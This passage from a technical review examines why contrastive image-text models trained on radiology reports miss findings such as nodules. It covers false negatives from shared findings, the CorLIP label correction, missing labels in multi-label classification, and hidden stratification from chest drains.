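| β-CLIP, main version, $\beta = 0$ | 3.6 | 90.7 | not reported |
| β-CLIP, main version, $\beta = 0.5$ | 30.9 | 89.0 | 46.0 |
| β-CLIP, yes/no version, $\beta = 0.5$ | 20.1 | 91.8 | 54.0 |

Good retrieval with long captions doesn't guarantee good results on details. Long-CLIP was far better than CLIP on Urban1k but no better than chance on the hard descriptions. The contrast is even stronger for β-CLIP with $\beta = 0$, which treats true sentences about an image as wrong answers unless they are the exact text in use.

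FG-OVD, however, averages the patch vectors within a region, whereas retrieval uses a single vector for the whole image. A low FG-OVD score can mean that the patch vectors aren't aligned with text, even if the encoder has the detail. Similarly, the main version's gain on FG-OVD doesn't show that the whole-image vector contains more detail. On Urban1k, that version scored only slightly higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the same long captions (89.0% against 88.6%).

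That ordinary fine-tuning also raised the FG-OVD score from CLIP's 12.0% to 22.0%, about half of the total improvement. Adding sentences with $\beta = 0.5$ raised the score to 29.2%, and adding phrases raised it to 30.9%. The main version was better than CLIP on details but 6.5 points worse at image-to-text retrieval on COCO. FG-CLIP, which trained with marked image regions and 10 million wrong descriptions made to resemble the correct ones, scored 46.1% on the hard descriptions.

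When the main version of β-CLIP used only captions and sentences, raising the batch size from 2,048 to 3,584 images lowered its score on FG-OVD, which tests details, from 29.2% to 25.8%, while Urban1k retrieval improved slightly. Zohra and colleagues suggest that the larger batch strengthened the loss for the whole image more than the loss for details. If they kept the number of epochs fixed, the larger batch also meant fewer training updates, which could explain some of the drop.

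### Could a radiology impression have the same effect?

None of these studies tested radiology reports, so applying their findings to such reports is conjecture. The impression is like an opening summary but comes at the end of the report. A model with CLIP's bias toward early tokens might therefore underweight the impression if it trained on whole reports, or never receive it if the text exceeded the token limit.

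CheXzero trains only on impressions, but the order of findings within an impression could still matter. CheXzero starts from CLIP's weights, so it may have inherited CLIP's bias toward early tokens. A nodule listed last might then affect the text vector less than an enlarged heart listed first.

An impression may also be a weaker shortcut than the summary of a photograph. When Lavoie and colleagues gave CLIP only the first sentence instead of the first two, image-to-text Recall@1 fell by 9.5 points on DOCCI and by 21.5 on Urban1k. They suggest that many of Urban1k's street scenes have similar summaries, so the model needs the next sentence to tell them apart. Chest X-rays look even more alike, and a short impression may fit many of them. The loss would then still reward the model for learning further details if the training text included them.

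ConVIRT randomly chooses one sentence at a time, which resembles the sampling in DeBias-CLIP. This prevents a summary from appearing in every training text and puts each sentence at the start when it is chosen. For models that train on longer text, a simple test would be to move the nodule sentence from the end of a report to the beginning and leave the rest unchanged. If the report then became a better match for X-rays that show nodules, at least part of the problem would be in the text encoder.

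## Radiology reports that share findings

Radiologists often write the same things about different patients. Suppose another report in the batch consists of the sentence "There is no pleural effusion." This is also true of the invented X-ray, which shows no effusion. But because the report belongs to another patient, the standard recipe gives it match label 0, and training lowers its similarity to the X-ray. A **compatible text** is a text that comes from another pair but is true of the image. Many papers call the pairing of an image with a compatible text a false negative.

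Radiology texts often fit images other than their own. Gao and colleagues drew 1,000 batches of 128 pairs from MIMIC-CXR and counted how many of the other 127 images a given sentence fitted. A sentence ruling out lung opacity (an unusually white area in the lung) fitted 85 of them on average. A sentence reporting an opacity fitted 14, and one reporting a fracture fitted 2. Ko and Park (2025), in *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic*, also found 15,829 identical reports in the MIMIC training data, which consist of the words "No acute cardiopulmonary process".

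Gao and colleagues argue that these wrong match labels cause two failures in radiology training, and that neither failure requires an explanation specific to medical images or medical language.

### Rise-then-fall and large-batch collapse

Their main experiments use 60,000 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. The text is the full report, the impression, or a single sentence drawn at random from the report at each step.

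At a batch size of 128, the zero-shot score rose to a peak and then fell, while the training loss kept going down. With full reports, the mean AUC over 14 classes (multiplied by 100) peaked at 66.1 and ended at 60.1. It fell from 68.1 to 61.1 with impressions and from 68.2 to 66.5 with sentences. At a batch size of 1,024, as described earlier, the model never learned with any of the three kinds of text.

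Gao and colleagues used the supervised baseline described earlier as a control. It showed no late fall, which they take as evidence against ordinary overfitting. But the control is weaker than it looks, because the classifier has only 14 labels per image to memorise, while the contrastive model can memorise the wording of every report.

The experiment with more data is better evidence against overfitting. Doubling the training set to 120,000 pairs should have made memorisation harder, but the fall after the peak was still 5.3 points with full reports. With impressions and sentences, the fall was slightly larger than with the smaller set.

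### Splitting the gradient

To see what the wrong labels do, take one image in a batch of $B$ texts, and let $m$ be the number of texts that are true of it, counting its own. Three lists of $B$ numbers describe the situation:

- $p$ contains the probabilities that the model currently gives to the texts.
- $e$ contains the standard match labels, 1 for the image's own text and 0 for the rest.
- $q$ contains labels that divide the credit equally, $1/m$ for each true text and 0 for the rest.

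A step of gradient descent on the scores moves them in the direction $e - p$. Adding and subtracting $q$ splits this direction in two:

$$e - p = \underbrace{(q - p)}_{\text{finding part}} + \underbrace{(e - q)}_{\text{pair part}}$$

The finding part raises the scores of all texts that are true of the image and lowers the others. It shrinks to zero as the model learns to do this. The pair part raises the score of the image's own text and lowers the scores of the other true texts. It doesn't contain $p$, so its size doesn't change as the model learns.

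Suppose about 30% of the texts in a batch of 128 are true of the image, so that $m = 38$. An untrained model gives each text a probability of 1/128, and the pushes on the scores are:

| Text | Finding part | Pair part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image's own text | +0.019 | +0.974 | +0.992 |
| Each of 37 compatible texts | +0.019 | −0.026 | −0.008 |
| Each of 90 false texts | −0.008 | 0 | −0.008 |

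In total, the contrastive loss pushes an image away from another image's text just as strongly when that text is true of the image as when it is false. The model can still learn the findings, because an image's own text is always true of it and the other texts are only sometimes true.

### The loss floor

Now suppose the model has learned the findings perfectly and uses nothing else. It gives the 38 true texts equal probability and the false ones none, so the image's own text gets 1/38. The loss is then

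$$-\ln\frac{1}{m} = \ln m = \ln 38 \approx 3.64$$

The arithmetic is the same as for the tied pairs in an earlier example. At this floor the finding part is zero, but the pair part still pulls on the image's own text with a strength of $1 - 1/m \approx 0.97$. Anything that raises only the true pair's score will lower the loss further. This could be phrasing or sentence order in the text, or a border marker or medical device in the image.

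Gao and colleagues offer this explanation for why the zero-shot score rises and then falls. Early in training, the model lowers the loss by learning findings, which also improves the zero-shot score. Once the loss nears its floor, only cues that identify the individual image-report pair can lower it further, and the model starts to represent those cues at the expense of the findings. A prompt such as "nodule" contains none of these cues, so zero-shot classification gets worse.

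The argument assumes that a model using only findings would score all true texts equally. But some true texts fit fewer X-rays than others. Suppose the other 37 texts are routine statements such as "no pneumothorax", and training has sampled the nodule sentence for this X-ray. A model that recognises nodules could give that sentence nearly all the probability, because it fits so few other X-rays. If this happens in a quarter of the steps and the loss is 3.64 in the rest, the average loss is about 2.7, which is well below the floor even though the model used no shortcut. A loss below $\ln m$ therefore shows that the model distinguishes between true texts, but it may do so by their clinical content.

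### Why large batches might fail

For large-batch collapse, Gao and colleagues compare the sizes of the two parts at the start of training. They measure the size of each part by its energy, the sum of its squared pushes. The pair part has $\Gamma$ times as much energy as the finding part, where

$$\Gamma = \frac{B(m-1)}{B-m}$$

The finding part's share of the total is $1/(1+\Gamma)$. If the proportion of true texts stays the same, this share falls roughly in proportion to $1/B$:

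| | $B = 128$, $m = 38$ | $B = 1{,}024$, $m = 307$ |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of an untrained model, $\ln B$ | 4.85 | 6.93 |
| Loss floor, $\ln m$ | 3.64 | 5.73 |
| Finding part's share of the energy | 1.9% | 0.23% |
| Rate at which raising all true texts together lowers the loss | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that in a large batch the pair part overwhelms the finding part before the model has learned any findings. The last row gives a reason to doubt this. If a change to the weights raises the scores of all the true texts by the same amount, the loss falls at a rate of $1 - m/B$, which is the same for both batches. The pair part doesn't oppose such a change, since its pushes on the true texts add up to zero. Learning the findings also lowers the loss by about 1.2 for both batches. The finding part's share falls because its push is divided among more texts, but the combined effect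 of those pushes is no weaker.

The pair part could still disrupt learning when the pushes on the scores are turned into changes to the weights, a step the proof doesn't cover. The learning rate may also matter, because a high rate can stop a model from learning. Gao and colleagues adapted the rate to the batch size, allowing up to four times the rate used at a batch size of 128. But the learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because the corrected labels described below made training on sentences work at a batch size of 1,024.

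*Contrastive learning of global and local features for medical image segmentation* (2020) found that training on medical scans alone, without reports, also did worse at a large batch size of 450. Scans of different patients can look alike, so wrong negatives might have contributed there too.

The formula's result also varies by finding. With the counts from MIMIC-CXR and a batch of 128, the finding part's share is about 0.4% for "no lung opacity", 6% for "lung opacity" and 32% for a fracture. By this measure, the wrong labels do the most damage to common normal statements and the least to rare findings such as nodules. Gao and colleagues argue, plausibly but without testing it, that each wrong negative matters more for a rare finding because the model gets so little signal about it.

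### CLEVR-Radiology

Gao and colleagues built CLEVR-Radiology, a set of 60,000 computer-generated images with reports, to separate the effect of shared findings from everything else about X-rays. Every image shows two cubes, a sphere and a cylinder in roughly fixed positions, which stand in for anatomy. Each object has a colour, a size and a material, so each image has 12 attributes. The normal values are grey, medium and rubber. Six of the attributes are abnormal in 20% of images and the other six in 3%.

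A program writes the reports from templates. It mentions every abnormality and some of the normal attributes, much as a radiologist would. The reports have 56,751 different wordings but only 707 patterns of abnormality. The images also contain random coloured patches that are unrelated to the report and could serve as shortcuts.

The rise-then-fall at a batch size of 256 and the collapse at 4,096 both occurred on this dataset, so neither failure requires medical images or medical language.

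The program records exactly what each text asserts, so Gao and colleagues could calculate the loss floor before training anything. The zero-shot score peaked when the training loss was close to this floor, for both full reports and sentences. They didn't fit the floor to the training results, so this is a successful prediction, and it suggests that the floor is a useful guide to when the score starts to decline, even if a model can pass it without shortcuts.

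They then replaced the standard match labels with labels that count every true text as a match. Training became stable at both batch sizes, and the model trained on sentences did better than a supervised classifier. Since the images and texts did not change, this is the clearest evidence that the standard labels cause the failures. A series of datasets with the same images but different amounts of overlap between the texts would test this further. If the theory is right, the failures should fade as the overlap shrinks.

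### Where the model looks for an enlarged heart

Nobody has a complete list of what each real X-ray shows, so Gao and colleagues looked for shortcuts by comparing the vector of each image patch with the vector of a phrase about an enlarged heart. They then checked whether the best-matching point was inside a box that radiologists had approved. This pointing accuracy fell from 0.394 at the model's peak to 0.213 at the end of training. In the examples they show, the match moved from the heart to markers and devices.

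The result fits the theory well, because the model had learned to find the heart and then got worse at it. An enlarged heart is also a large, common finding, so the decline is probably not due to difficulty. But the test covers only one finding, and it measures how well the patches match a phrase, so the image encoder could still contain information that a linear probe would recover.

### CorLIP

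The proposed remedy, CorLIP, changes only the match labels:

1. Before training, a program reads every report and lists the findings that it records as present or absent. This list stands in for what the X-ray shows.
2. The program makes a similar list for each text used in training.
3. A sentence counts as true of an X-ray if all the findings it asserts agree with the X-ray's list. A longer text gets a score equal to the fraction that agree, so a report that is right about four findings out of five gets 0.8.
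4. The scores, scaled so that the labels for each image sum to 1, replace the standard labels. The other direction of the loss uses the same scores scaled for each text.

A text isn't penalised for findings it leaves out. The X-ray's own report may also omit findings, so this is partly a problem of missing labels. If the program recognises no finding in a text, the text keeps its standard labels.

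Gao and colleagues tried two schemes for listing the findings. One uses CheXbert, an automatic labeller for chest X-ray reports, and has 13 broad categories. The other uses MedGemma, a medical language model, and has 30 categories, many of them with separate entries for left and right. The table shows mean AUC on MIMIC-CXR, multiplied by 100, at a batch size of 128:

| Match labels | Text | Peak | Final |
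|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Full report | 66.1 | 60.1 |
| Standard | Impression | 68.1 | 61.1 |
| Standard | Sentence | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| CorLIP, 13 categories | Full report | 77.3 | 75.4 |
| CorLIP, 13 categories | Impression | 79.0 | 72.5 |
| CorLIP, 13 categories | Sentence | 81.6 | 81.4 |
| CorLIP, 30 categories | Full report | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| CorLIP, 30 categories | Impression | 70.8 | 63.4 |
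| CorLIP, 30 categories | Sentence | 75.8 | 75.8 |

The late drop almost disappears with sentences. With impressions, the corrected models still lose about 7 points after the peak, as much as the standard model. Gao and colleagues say this is because impressions are incomplete summaries that combine several findings, so one score can't represent them well.

Additional data also helped more with corrected labels. Doubling the training set raised the peak from 81.6 to 86.5 for corrected sentences and from 68.2 to 70.6 for standard ones.

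At a batch size of 1,024, training on corrected sentences succeeded, but training on corrected reports and impressions was still unreliable. With the 30-category scheme, the peak for sentences rose from 71.1 at a batch size of 16 to 77.0 at 512, and was still 75.7 at 2,048. So large batches can help in radiology, but fixing the labels doesn't always make training with them reliable.

The same pattern appeared in CT. Gao and colleagues trained on 25,528 abdominal CT scans with their reports and measured the mean AUC over 30 findings. With standard training on full reports, the AUC peaked at 67.9 and then fell by about 5 points. It peaked at 75.8 with standard training on sentences and at 79.3 with CorLIP on sentences. Training on sentences, without changing the labels, therefore accounted for more than two thirds of the total improvement.

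Sentences also reduce the late fall in the chest X-ray results, from 6.0 points to 1.7 under the standard labels. Wrong negatives don't obviously explain this, because a short sentence is true of more images than a full report is. A simpler explanation is that random sentences vary the text paired with each image, which makes the pair harder to memorise.

### What the scores leave open

The 13-category scheme is very close to the labels used for evaluation on MIMIC-CXR, which also come from an automatic reading of the reports. Its advantage is much smaller elsewhere. The table shows results for training on sentences, all multiplied by 100. VinDr is a chest X-ray collection with 28 labels, and the last column is pointing accuracy over all the phrases in the test set:

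| Match labels | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | VinDr | Pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.2 | 82.1 | 83.1 | 30.7 |
| CorLIP, 13 categories | 81.6 | 85.6 | 83.7 | 37.7 |
| CorLIP, 30 categories | 75.8 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 41.6 |

The 13-category scheme gains 13.4 points on MIMIC-CXR but only 0.6 on VinDr. The 30-category scheme gains more evenly, between 4 and 8 points on the three classification tests, and its gains are a better estimate of the correction's effect.

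CorLIP both stops training from pushing true texts away from an image and gives the model information about which texts agree on a finding. This information resembles the labels of a supervised classifier, so some of the improvement could come from added supervision. Gao and colleagues ran each configuration once and chose the peaks on MIMIC-CXR using the test set, so small differences in the results mean little.

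The main gap for studying neglect is that the results are averages, and the appendices give no AUC for individual findings. CorLIP could raise the mean by 7 points without improving nodule detection.

The correction could itself cause some neglect. The 13-category scheme doesn't distinguish left from right, so it treats "left pleural effusion" as a correct description of an X-ray with an effusion on the right. The loss then no longer rewards the model for telling the two apart. The 30-category scheme would record the invented report's finding as a mass or nodule in the right lung, but not that it is small or in the upper lobe. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point out that a very detailed scheme has the opposite one, since hardly any texts would count as compatible and the labels would be almost the same as the standard ones.

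### Other ways to correct false negatives

Researchers had tried to correct these labels before. According to *ARC-CT* (2026), which identifies the same problem in chest CT, MedCLIP replaced the yes/no match labels with graded ones based on clinical similarity. Ko and Park also used graded labels, based on the similarity of the reports' wording, findings and relations between findings. They set similarities below a threshold to zero so that weakly related reports wouldn't count as partial matches.

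Ko and Park also directly tested the effect of having more compatible texts by adding 130,000 normal X-rays to MIMIC-CXR, all with the text "No active lung lesion". The AUC for pneumonia fell from 81.2 to 77.2 with standard labels. It fell less, from 84.4 to 82.1, with graded labels based on wording and findings. The extra X-rays also helped models pick the one normal report from among 2,999 abnormal ones. Two models trained without them succeeded at most 3.1% of the time, while a standard model trained with them succeeded 84.3% of the time.

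When Gao and colleagues reran this method on full reports, its score on MIMIC-CXR peaked at 78.9 and ended at 77.9, slightly better than CorLIP on the same text. On VinDr it scored 84.1, compared with 87.3 for CorLIP with 30 categories. Checking whether each statement is true may therefore transfer better than comparing whole reports, but both approaches prevent most of the drop in scores late in training.

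The strongest evidence against simply relabelling compatible texts comes from Yoon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SentZero*. They trained on several sentences from each report, with 256 images in a batch, and looked for sentences that also occurred in another image's report. They compared several ways of handling them. The first two columns of scores are AUCs on two chest X-ray collections, and the third is pointing accuracy on another, all multiplied by 100:

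| Treatment of shared sentences | Open-I | PadChest | Pointing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard labels | 88.6 | 86.3 | 71.2 |
| Left out of the loss | 88.2 | 86.4 | 69.2 |
| Relabelled as matches | 84.9 | 79.0 | 51.4 |
| Standard labels plus a separate loss for the best-matching patches | 88.9 | 86.1 | 73.2 |

Leaving out the wrong negatives made little difference to classification and lowered pointing accuracy, and relabelling them made almost everything worse. This suggests that wrong negatives didn't cause most of the harm. The standard labels also didn't lead to a collapse, even though each batch contained several sentences per image.

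The two studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Yoon and colleagues started from an image encoder already trained on chest X-rays and updated most of it only through a small add-on, so it needed to learn less and could lose less of its earlier training. They also kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which could hide a late decline. Weighting may also matter, because CorLIP divides a fixed total among all the true texts. If each relabelled sentence instead counted as a full match, common statements such as "no pneumothorax" would dominate the loss. These comparisons also come from single runs.

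Papers also disagree about whether two X-rays should count as alike because neither shows a finding. CorLIP counts them as alike, and so does *CXR-Retrieve* (2026), which bases its graded labels on shared findings and shared absences. Zhao and Li (2026) argue in *PLRS-IC* that this would discard useful negatives, since two X-rays without an effusion may have nothing else in common. Their method reduces the weight of a negative only when both patients have the finding, and does so more strongly for rare findings. If the rarest finding occurs in 1% of cases, a negative that shares it gets weight 0, while one that shares a finding present in 20% of cases gets 0.42.

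The reweighting alone raised the mean AUC over six datasets from 0.850 to 0.854, and adding a separate change for front and side views raised it to 0.859. Zhao and Li also report pointing accuracy for each finding. The mean rose from 0.535 to 0.557, but accuracy fell from 0.184 to 0.171 for fractures and from 0.897 to 0.821 for emphysema (damaged, overinflated lungs). It stayed at 0.325 for nodules.

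Some recent methods avoid having to label every pair as a match or a non-match. *SCCL-DT* (2026) leaves suspicious pairs out of the loss instead of labeling them as matches. *Non-Contrastive Vision-Language Learning* (2026) uses no negatives. It trains the image encoder to predict the text's embedding and adds a penalty that keeps the embeddings spread out. On three chest X-ray datasets, it beat several standard baselines and its training runs were more consistent. This fits the view that negatives cause some of the trouble in radiology, though the method changes much more than the match labels.

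### Wrong match labels or simplicity bias?

Simplicity bias, discussed earlier, could also explain why a model misses a nodule. Gao and colleagues don't discuss it, but the two explanations are compatible because wrong match labels reward the model for finding something that identifies each pair, and simplicity bias could determine what it finds. The model is likely to find markers and devices because they are bright and have sharp edges.

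The explanations predict different patterns during training. If simplicity bias is the main cause, the score for enlarged hearts should rise early while the score for nodules stays low throughout. If wrong match labels are the main cause, the model should learn a finding and then lose it, and this could happen to easy findings as well as hard ones. The fall in pointing accuracy for enlarged hearts fits the second pattern, but it isn't decisive, because Xue and colleagues saw a model learn subclasses and later lose them, and suspected simplicity bias there too.

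CLEVR-Radiology would allow a cleaner test because one could vary the size or faintness of an object and the overlap between reports independently. Simplicity bias predicts that the model will learn smaller or fainter objects less well even when every report fits only one image, while the theory of wrong match labels predicts that more overlap will make learning worse even when every object is easy to see.

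On real X-rays, the most informative experiment would compare standard and corrected labels for each finding, alongside a supervised baseline. If correcting the labels raised performance on nodules to the supervised baseline, the wrong labels would be the likely cause of the original gap. If performance improved on enlarged hearts but not on nodules, the gap on nodules would need another explanation, such as simplicity bias or too few examples.

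## What multi-label classification shows about neglected labels

Multi-label classification is the task of predicting several yes/no labels from one image, such as the four for the invented report. A classifier trained this way can't succeed by matching the image to its report, and its loss contains no negatives from other patients. But it can still miss findings, so some causes of neglect must be unrelated to the contrastive loss.

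### One loss term for each finding

The classifier gives finding $k$ a score $x_k$, and the sigmoid function turns the score into a probability, $p_k = 1/(1+e^{-x_k})$. The usual loss, binary cross-entropy, adds up one term for each finding:

$$L = -\sum_{k}\left[y_k\log p_k + (1-y_k)\log(1-p_k)\right]$$

Here $y_k$ is the label. The gradient for each score is the prediction minus the label:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_k} = p_k - y_k$$

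Suppose the classifier gives the central line in the invented X-ray a probability of 0.99 and the nodule 0.02. The gradients are −0.01 and −0.98, so the next training step hardly changes the score for the line but strongly raises the score for the nodule. The nodule's gradient would still be −0.98 if the classifier had missed the line. Under the contrastive loss, all the content of a report shares one gradient of size $1-p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability given to the true report. If the heart and the line already bring that probability to 0.97, the shared gradient has a size of only 0.03, even if the model has missed the nodule.

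The same difference appears in how much the loss falls when a model learns to detect nodules, if they are present in 2% of X-rays and independent of the other findings. A classifier that ignores the image and always answers 2% has an average loss of 0.098 on this label. Perfect detection removes all of it, whatever else the classifier has learned. The contrastive figures below continue the earlier example with 128 pairs in a batch:

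| Loss | Findings already learned | Fall in loss from learning nodules |
|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | Any number | 0.098 |
| Contrastive | 4 | 0.06 |
| Contrastive | 12 | 0.0008 |

The first row shows that learning other findings doesn't reduce a classifier's reward for learning nodules. It doesn't show that a classifier learns nodules faster, because the two losses have different scales.

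### Why classifiers still miss findings

Rarity weakens the training signal even when each finding has its own term in the loss. Learning to detect a central line, present in 30% of X-rays, lowers the loss by up to 0.61, about six times as much as learning to detect nodules, present in 2%. In a batch of 100 X-rays, two of them with nodules, a classifier that predicts a 2% chance of a nodule for every image gets a gradient of −0.98 from each positive and +0.02 from each of the 98 negatives, which add up to zero. It can improve only by finding image features that distinguish the positives from the negatives, and the batch has only two positives to learn from.

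All the findings also share one encoder. If $h$ is the list of features that the encoder produces and $w_k$ is the last layer's weights for finding $k$, the gradient for the features is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,w_k$$

When the nodule's weights are close to zero, as they may be early in training, hardly any of the −0.98 reaches the encoder. The encoder then learns features that suit findings whose weights grow sooner. If it is small, it may have little capacity left for the other findings.

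Co-occurrence can hide the resulting gap, as in the earlier case of hearts and effusions. Suppose 70% of patients with a pleural effusion have an enlarged heart, compared with 20% of patients without one. A classifier that detects only enlarged hearts would reach an AUC of 0.75 for effusion.

Marsden, McGuinness and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Class-Level Difficulty Factors in Multi-Label Classification Problems*, tried to measure what makes a label hard. They used WWW Crowd, a set of 10,000 video clips of crowds with 94 labels such as "walk" and "fight". Their measure of success was average precision, which is high when the clips with a label come near the top of the classifier's ranking. Its correlation with the label's frequency was only 0.42, so in a linear fit frequency explains about 18% of the variation between labels. They proposed four factors, each scaled to a maximum of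 1:

- **Frequency:** the logarithm of the number of training examples.
- **Visual variation:** the largest cosine distance between an example and the average of all examples with the label, using features from a network pretrained on ImageNet.
- **Semantic abstraction:** how concrete the label's word is, according to ratings that 4,000 volunteers gave to 40,000 English words.
- **Co-occurrence:** the average number of other labels that appear alongside it.

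Even the 0.42 is partly a result of using average precision. A random ranking has an average precision about equal to the label's frequency, so rare labels start from a lower baseline, which isn't the case with AUC.

Marsden and colleagues then weighted each label's loss by the reciprocal of its factor. The mean average precision on the validation clips rose from 0.710 to 0.734 with frequency alone and to 0.743 with all four factors. On everyday photographs with 250 attribute labels, the four factors raised it from 0.121 to 0.141. But weighting by visual variation also raised precision on the clips, to 0.732, even though the reciprocal gives less weight to the most varied labels, which should be the harder ones. The gains therefore don't show that each factor measures difficulty.

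For X-rays, frequency and visual variation are the easiest of the four to apply. Nodules are rare and differ in size and position, while enlarged hearts are all in roughly the same place. Size and contrast are not among the four, though earlier results suggest that both matter.

### Labels that the report leaves out

A report may not mention a nodule because there is none, because the radiologist overlooked it, or because the radiologist thought it too unimportant to mention. A program that turns reports into labels often records all three cases as 0.

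In *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels*, Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2021) measured the harm from such labels in an extreme case. They took photographs with complete labels, kept one positive label per image at random and discarded the rest. The simplest way to train on these labels is to assume that every other label is negative. COCO photographs show about three of the 80 object categories, so only about two of the 79 assumed negatives are wrong.

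To separate the effects of missing and wrong labels, Cole and colleagues also trained classifiers on one positive label plus all the true negatives. The table shows the mean average precision (%) on COCO and on NUS-WIDE, a set of photographs from Flickr. In the "frozen" columns only the last layer learns, while in the "fine-tuned" columns the whole network does:

| Training labels | COCO, frozen | COCO, fine-tuned | NUS-WIDE, frozen | NUS-WIDE, fine-tuned |
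|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | 70.0 | 75.8 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| One positive, all true negatives | 67.0 | 70.5 | 49.0 | 46.9 |
| One positive, the rest assumed negative | 62.3 | 64.1 | 46.2 | 42.0 |

On COCO with fine-tuning, removing the extra positive labels lowered the score by 5.3 points, and marking them as negative lowered it by another 6.4. With a frozen encoder, the drops were 3.0 and 4.7 points. Cole and colleagues think the damage is greater when the wrong labels can change the encoder's features. Results on NUS-WIDE partly support this, because fine-tuning improved the classifier with complete labels but made it worse with assumed negatives. Fine-tuning also made it somewhat worse with true negatives, so wrong labels weren't the only problem.

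Cole and colleagues recovered much of the loss by softening the labels from 0 and 1 to 0.05 and 0.95, training only the last layer at first, and then fine-tuning the whole network for five epochs. These changes raised the fine-tuned scores from 64.1 to 69.2 on COCO and from 42.0 to 50.5 on NUS-WIDE.

Their experiment removes labels at random, but radiologists don't omit findings at random. If reports omitted a random 40% of central lines, the best prediction for a classifier trained on them would be 0.6 instead of 1 for an X-ray with an obvious line. With enough data, the classifier could still rank every X-ray with a line above every X-ray without one. If reports instead mention 90% of large nodules and 30% of tiny ones, the classifier learns to give tiny nodules a low score, because it learns what radiologists choose to report. Cole and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, since people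 labelling photographs may be more likely to skip small objects.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example from MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. A radiologist who reviewed the images found that the original labels had marked only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave out findings that don't matter for the patient's care. A classifier's AUC was 0.76 for this disease and 0.98 for metal hardware, even though the disease was about four times as common (43% against 11%). The signs of the disease are also subtle, so the poor labels probably explain only part of the gap.

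How well a classifier detects missing labels also depends on the stage of training. In *Simple and Robust Loss Design for Multi-Label Learning with Missing Labels*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on COCO with 40% of the labels left. Early in training, it gave some of the missing objects noticeably higher probabilities than objects that were absent from the image. A threshold of 0.3 picked out only some of the missing labels, but with few errors. By late training the difference had disappeared, because the network had memorised the wrong labels. This resembles the late decline in radiology training, but here the cause is wrong labels within an image, and no contrastive loss is involved.

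"Simple and Robust Loss Design for Multi-Label Learning with Missing Labels" proposes two changes to the loss. Under binary cross-entropy, a label of 0 pushes the score down with strength $p$, the predicted probability. If an object is present but unlabeled and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.9, its score is wrongly pushed down with strength 0.9. The Hill loss replaces the term for negatives with $(1.5-p)\,p^2$, which pushes with strength $3p^2(1-p)^2$. This strength peaks at 0.19 when $p = 0.5$ and falls to 0.024 at $p = 0.9$. The other change, self-paced loss correction, treats a negative label as positive whenever the prediction exceeds a threshold.

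Both changes work only if the classifier has begun to recognise the object. If it gives an unreported nodule a probability of 0.05, the correction never starts, so a finding that the classifier neglects from the beginning would benefit least.

### Pneumothorax and the chest drain

Binary cross-entropy keeps an easy finding from taking the training signal away from other findings, but gradient starvation can still occur between two kinds of evidence for the same finding. For example, doctors often treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. Once the model predicts a pneumothorax with probability 0.99 from the drain alone, a gradient of only −0.01 remains for learning to recognise the edge of the collapsed lung.

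Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found evidence of this in ChestX-ray14. A radiologist looked through the errors of a standard classifier and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. He then labelled the test images for drains:

| Pneumothorax cases | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain. The classifier therefore did better on patients already being treated than on untreated patients, whose lives might depend on a diagnosis. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this **hidden stratification**. One label covers several visually different groups without separate labels, so average performance can hide failure in one of them.

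If every group has the same negative cases, the overall AUC is the average of the groups' AUCs, weighted by their shares of the positive cases. With an AUC of 0.94 for the 80% of positive cases that have a drain, the AUC for those without one could fall to 0.50 and the overall AUC would still be 0.85. For the published group AUCs, the formula gives an overall AUC of 0.91, but the published figure is 0.87, so the three AUCs probably don't share the same negatives. The 0.17 gap in AUC between cases with and without a drain is still large.

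The gap doesn't prove that the classifier used the drain, because cases with a drain may differ in other ways. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides further evidence from CheXpert, where the proportion of patients with drains differs between men and women. The performance of pneumothorax classifiers differed significantly between the sexes on the natural mix of cases, but not significantly after the researchers balanced the data by drain. They attribute much of the original gap between the sexes to the drain.

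Hidden stratification can occur without a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a hip-fracture classifier with an AUC of 0.994, which detected 98% of all fractures but only 90% of the subtle ones. Not every classifier has the drain problem, however. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues, 2021) tested a commercial chest X-ray model on subgroups that included patients with a drain, and found no subgroup with clearly worse pneumothorax detection.

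People can only label subgroups they already suspect, so the 2019 study also searched for subgroups automatically. It grouped the pneumothorax cases by the classifier's internal features and compared groups with high and low error rates. Drains were present in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group. The same method did not usefully separate the subgroups in MURA, so a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that there are no high-error subgroups.

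A contrastive model can make the same substitution. If reports often mention a pneumothorax and its drain together, the model can match the drain in the image to the word "pneumothorax" in the text. The zero-shot AUC would then be high on treated patients, and a linear probe trained on the same mix of cases could also rely on the drain.

### Micro and macro averages

There are two common ways to average recall, the share of positive cases that a classifier finds. A micro average pools the positive cases of all findings, so common findings dominate it. A macro average calculates recall for each finding and then takes the mean, so each finding counts equally. A hypothetical test set shows how they differ:

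| Finding | Positive cases | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 400 | 360 | 0.90 |
| Pleural effusion | 300 | 270 | 0.90 |
| Central line | 280 | 252 | 0.90 |
| Nodule | 20 | 0 | 0.00 |
| **Micro average** | 1,000 | 882 | **0.88** |
| **Macro average** | | | **0.68** |

The nodules barely affect the micro average. They do affect the macro average, but only because there are so few findings. With many findings, the macro average can hide a failure on one of them, just as a mean AUC can. Accuracy is even less informative. If the set contains 1,000 X-rays, a classifier that never reports a nodule is right about nodules 98% of the time.

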